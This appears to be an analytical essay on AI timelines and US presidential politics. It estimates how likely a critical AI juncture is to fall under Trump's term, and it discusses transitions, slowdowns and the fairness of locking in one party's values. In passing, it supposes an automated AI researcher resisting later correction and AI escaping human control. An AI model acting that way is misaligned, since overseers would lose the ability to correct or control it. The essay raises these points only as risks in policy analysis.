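Other actions suggest an effort to bind later presidents, or at least to use power while it lasts. A later president could not revoke the statute on state AI laws that Trump requested, or the House bill on the Unbiased AI Principles, if either became law. Trump's attack on Anthropic also went well beyond the limits in his own order. Democrats have not yet had a chance to respond in government, so nobody yet knows whether they would only revoke Trump's directives or also impose terms of their own.

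Democrats and Republicans may also disagree about who broke the understanding first. Republicans can point to Biden's equity goal, and Democrats can point to Trump's rules for model outputs. If each party believes the other has already broken it, neither has much reason to hold back when it next takes office.

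## Which president would be in office at the critical juncture

If Democrats and Republicans each believe that the other has already abandoned restraint, a lot depends on who is president when AI systems become hard to change. Donald Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, after voters choose his successor on 7 November 2028. A critical juncture before his term ends would fall under a Republican president, and a later one could fall under either party.

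Who is in office at that point might matter a great deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises a 2025 scenario in which AI research speeds up sharply. If developers succeed in making the resulting AI do what they want, power goes by default to a few dozen technology owners and members of the US executive branch. This group is too divided to rule as a dictatorship, so a president in that scenario would have to share control with the companies.

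### What the forecasts predict

The AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, now gives some of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

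In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast an easier milestone, the "automated coder", defined as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had a median forecast of mid-2028 at the time, meaning he thought the milestone equally likely to arrive before or after that date.

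OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning and alignment by March 2028, eight months before the election, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* OpenAI has not given a probability of meeting that target.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" is 3 September 2027. This means a single system that can, among other things, pass a text conversation test, do well on a college-entrance maths exam and learn an old video game. The site's "general AI" must pass a longer and harder conversation test and assemble a complicated model car. Its median date is 8 November 2030, though it has been as late as October 2032 during 2026.

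The experts the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in spring 2026 expected a much longer wait. Their median forecast for when AI would outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation was 2050, assuming this happens before 2100.

None of these is a forecast of lock-in. For a president's values to become permanent, an automated researcher would have to acquire a decisive role, pass on those values and resist later correction. The researcher might also not follow anyone's values. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher. If AI escaped human control, the president's party would make little difference.

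### The chance of arrival before the inauguration

A simple calculation turns a median into a chance of arrival under the current president. Suppose the chance of arrival is the same in every year until the milestone is reached. If the median is *m* years away, half the probability remains after *m* years, a quarter after 2*m* years, and so on. The chance of arrival within *t* years is therefore:

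1 − 2<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>

From early December 2026, the inauguration is about 2.13 years away, and Metaculus's median date for general AI, November 2030, is 3.93 years away. The chance that general AI arrives before the inauguration is therefore 1 − 2<sup>−2.13/3.93</sup>, or about 31%.

| Milestone and median | Years to the median | Chance before 20 January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, mid-2027 | 0.57 | 92% |
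| Superhuman AI researcher, end of 2027 | 1.07 | 75% |
| Automated coder, mid-2028 (April forecast) | 1.57 | 61% |
| General AI, November 2030 | 3.93 | 31% |
| General AI, October 2032 | 5.87 | 22% |
| AI better than most professionals, 2050 | about 23 | 6% |

Lifland and colleagues' forecast for white-collar work needs a different calculation because it gives a chance instead of a median. The inauguration is about twice as far away as the start of 2028. If there is a 35% chance of arrival by the start of 2028, and the same chance between then and the inauguration if it hasn't yet arrived, the chance of no arrival is 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%. That leaves a 58% chance of arrival before the inauguration. If the chance of arrival in each period is 65% instead, the result is 88%.

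The formula assumes the same chance every year, but real forecasts do not, so its estimates can be too low or too high. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Based only on his 2034 median, the formula gives a 17% chance before the inauguration, which is too low because he already gives 25% by 2027. For Metaculus's weakly general AI, the formula gives 86%, which is too high. Interpolating between the forecasters' median and 1 November 2029, the date by which they give a 75% chance, yields about 66%.

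Both errors occur because a single yearly rate cannot represent Alexander's uncertainty. He allows for very early and very late dates because he does not know whether AI will speed up its own development or run short of computing power. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project adds that late dates spread over more years because computing power and research staff will grow more slowly in future.

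Manifold, a play-money prediction market, offers a more direct estimate. In April 2026, traders on its question *Will we get AGI before 2029?* put the chance at 29%. The question defines AGI loosely, and the estimate predates the evidence that changed many forecasts in November.

### How much weight the early dates can bear

That evidence came mostly from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the report helped move Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027. By the formula above, that change raises the chance that one arrives under Trump from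 about a third to at least three-quarters.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying competitors could use it. Mowshowitz accepts the general direction of the new forecasts but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%.

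Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much slower progress on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly supports him. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those lasting four to eight hours, up from 13%. The October figures are far below what a company would need to dismiss its researchers, but progress was still fast. Naam also uses little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, because Anthropic has released less.

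The forecasters' record of revisions is another reason for caution. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's median from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 later that year and 2027 by the end of 2022, although the milestone was not always the same. By 2025 he had moved his median later. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Three months later they moved their dates sharply earlier. An estimate of which president will be in office at the critical juncture can therefore change substantially within a few months.

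### Why the length of the juncture matters

A juncture that lasts months can fall within one presidency, while one that lasts a decade must include at least two inaugurations. If a one-year juncture is equally likely to begin at any point in a four-year term, it has a one-in-four chance of including an inauguration. Since 1952 the party in the White House has changed at 58% of presidential elections, so the chance of a change of party during the juncture is 25% × 58%, or about 14%.

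| Length of the juncture | Chance it includes an inauguration | Chance it includes a change of party |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.5% | 7% |
| 1 year | 25% | 14% |
| 3.5 years | 88% | 51% |
| 10 years | 100% | 87% |

The last column treats elections as independent, although a party that has held the White House for only one term has usually won the next election. It also counts a change that comes near the end of the juncture, when little may be left to decide.

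Forecasters disagree about which row is realistic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration METR found keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) within a year. In a February 2025 listing, Metaculus put the gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence at 42.2 months, close to the table's 3.5-year row.

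AI also takes time to spread after someone builds it. Alexander sees a 25% chance that it will take less than three years to go from AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that *does* half of them, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten. For AI to be doing half of knowledge work by January 2029, it would first have to become that capable, which has about a 29% chance on his figures, and then spread in under about two years. If these are independent, the chance of both is at most 29% × 25%, or about 7%. They may not be, because very capable AI could speed up its own adoption.

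Slow adoption makes it more likely that several presidents will decide how government uses advanced AI, even if a laboratory builds it under Trump. It also gives voters time to respond to values built into common products. It offers much less protection against secret use by people already in power, because a small group that kept the best system to itself would not need to wait for ordinary offices to adopt it.

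### The weeks between election and inauguration

From 7 November 2028 until 20 January 2029, Trump will keep all the powers of the presidency after voters have chosen his successor. The Constitution bars him from being elected again, so he will have no future election to lose. If the Democrats have won, fear of retaliation would do little to restrain the Republicans, because their rivals would be about to take power anyway. Any chance for the Republicans to make their values permanent would also be their last for at least four years.

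Outgoing presidents have used this period to make AI policy. Trump signed his order on nine principles for federal AI a month after losing the 2020 election, and Biden signed one on AI data centres six days before leaving office. Biden's order lasted about six months. A successor can easily revoke a late order, but might find it harder to reverse a late change in who controls a powerful system.

The transition period is short, so the constant-rate formula, with a median of November 2030, gives only about a 2.5% chance that general AI arrives in those particular weeks. A critical juncture is more likely to overlap with a transition because it lasts longer than the arrival itself. A six-month juncture that began at a random point in a presidential term would overlap with a transition period about 18% of the time.

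Officials and companies could also resist more easily during a transition. A general or an engineer who receives a questionable instruction in December 2028 may only have to delay for a few weeks, until the next president takes office. This protection would weaken if AI systems did the work instead and followed the outgoing president's instructions immediately.

### How a slowdown could change who is in office

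In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to slow down together and sought "an extra year or two". The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. A delay of that length could move an AI milestone from this presidency into the next.

If development stopped for a year and then resumed at the same pace, every possible arrival date would be a year later, and the time available before the inauguration would fall from 2.13 years to 1.13. A two-year pause would leave 0.13 years, or about seven weeks.

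| Milestone and original median | No pause | One-year pause | Two-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, end of 2027 | 75% | 52% | 8% |
| General AI, November 2030 | 31% | 18% | 2% |

A real slowdown would probably reduce the pace of research without stopping it, so its effect would be smaller. But the table shows why nobody can treat the date as independent of politics. A party that expects to lose in 2028 has a reason to speed up AI development before then, and its rival has a reason to slow it down. Either could sincerely give other reasons, such as competition with China or the danger of losing control, and outsiders could not easily tell which motive mattered. Republicans could therefore suspect that people who want a pause on safety grounds are waiting for a Democratic president.

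Longer slowdowns depend on several presidents. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Americans would elect presidents in 2032 and 2036, and either winner might abandon the delay. Changes of president would make such a slowdown harder to keep, just as they make a directive on equity or DEI harder to keep. A statute would last longer, and Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that Amodei has since published a second essay on what AI legislation should include.

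### How politicians and companies discuss the timing

In an interview that TIME quoted in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected AGI to arrive during Trump's term, though he called AGI "a very sloppy term". In November 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI would not arrive in Trump's second term and that national policy had been built around a false premise. He described Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, as angry at having been misled by the original AI 2027 scenario.

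Some members of Congress want action before any election could change the president. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, saying "it can't wait until 2027". It reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with the Democrats, also called for a response. Both warned about losing control of AI, and neither argued that their own party should be in office if that danger arrives. Even after Democrats take control of Congress in January, Trump could veto any bill they pass.

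In *Special Edition*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, expects AI to be the number-one issue of the 2028 presidential election. He compares the moment to 1932, when Franklin Roosevelt won office after industrialisation had transformed American life. If he is right, voters in 2028 will have a better chance than those in 2024 to choose a president with AI in mind. He also warns that the campaign's defining issues may not be visible yet, so voters could still vote on jobs or electricity prices while the more lasting decisions concern who controls the AI systems.

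### Whether an even chance would make the result fair

If each party had an equal chance of holding office when values became permanent, one could defend the result as a kind of lottery. The philosopher John Broome argues that drawing lots can be fair when several people have equal claims to something they cannot share. If some administration must set the values, and neither party has a better claim, an even chance treats their supporters equally. The decision would also belong to an elected government instead of a company's owners.

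Americans already accept that chance affects some lasting decisions. Jimmy Carter appointed no Supreme Court justices in his four years in office, while Trump appointed three in his first term, mostly because of when seats became vacant. Many people dislike this, but few think it makes the justices' rulings invalid.

A Supreme Court majority can change as justices die or retire, and Congress and the states can amend the Constitution. If AI values were permanent, the losing side would have no such chance to reverse the outcome. With even odds in each election, a party has a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing all ten of ten elections, compared with a 1 in 2 chance of losing a single draw for permanent control. Each party's expected share of power is the same in both cases, but repeated elections make it very unlikely that either party gets none.

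A lottery is also hard to justify when people can avoid it. Two parties that disagree about equity could keep AI systems open to correction, so that neither set of values becomes permanent. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that people who did not know their own religious or moral convictions would refuse to gamble with freedom of conscience, even if everyone had an equal chance of imposing their beliefs on the others. His argument is stronger for people outside the lottery, including foreigners, Americans who share neither party's values, and everyone born later.

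The parties' chances are also no longer even, because Republicans will hold the White House until January 2029 unless something extraordinary happens. If *p* is the chance that the juncture comes before then, and each party has an even chance afterwards, the Republicans' total chance of being in office at the juncture is *p* + (1 − *p*)/2. For illustration, if the juncture coincided with one of these milestones, the Republicans' chance would be 53% using the 6% figure for the 2050 median, 66% using the 31% figure for general AI, and about 87% using the 75% figure for a superhuman researcher. Nor is this a fair lottery, since a president or a company that can speed up or delay development can shift those odds further.
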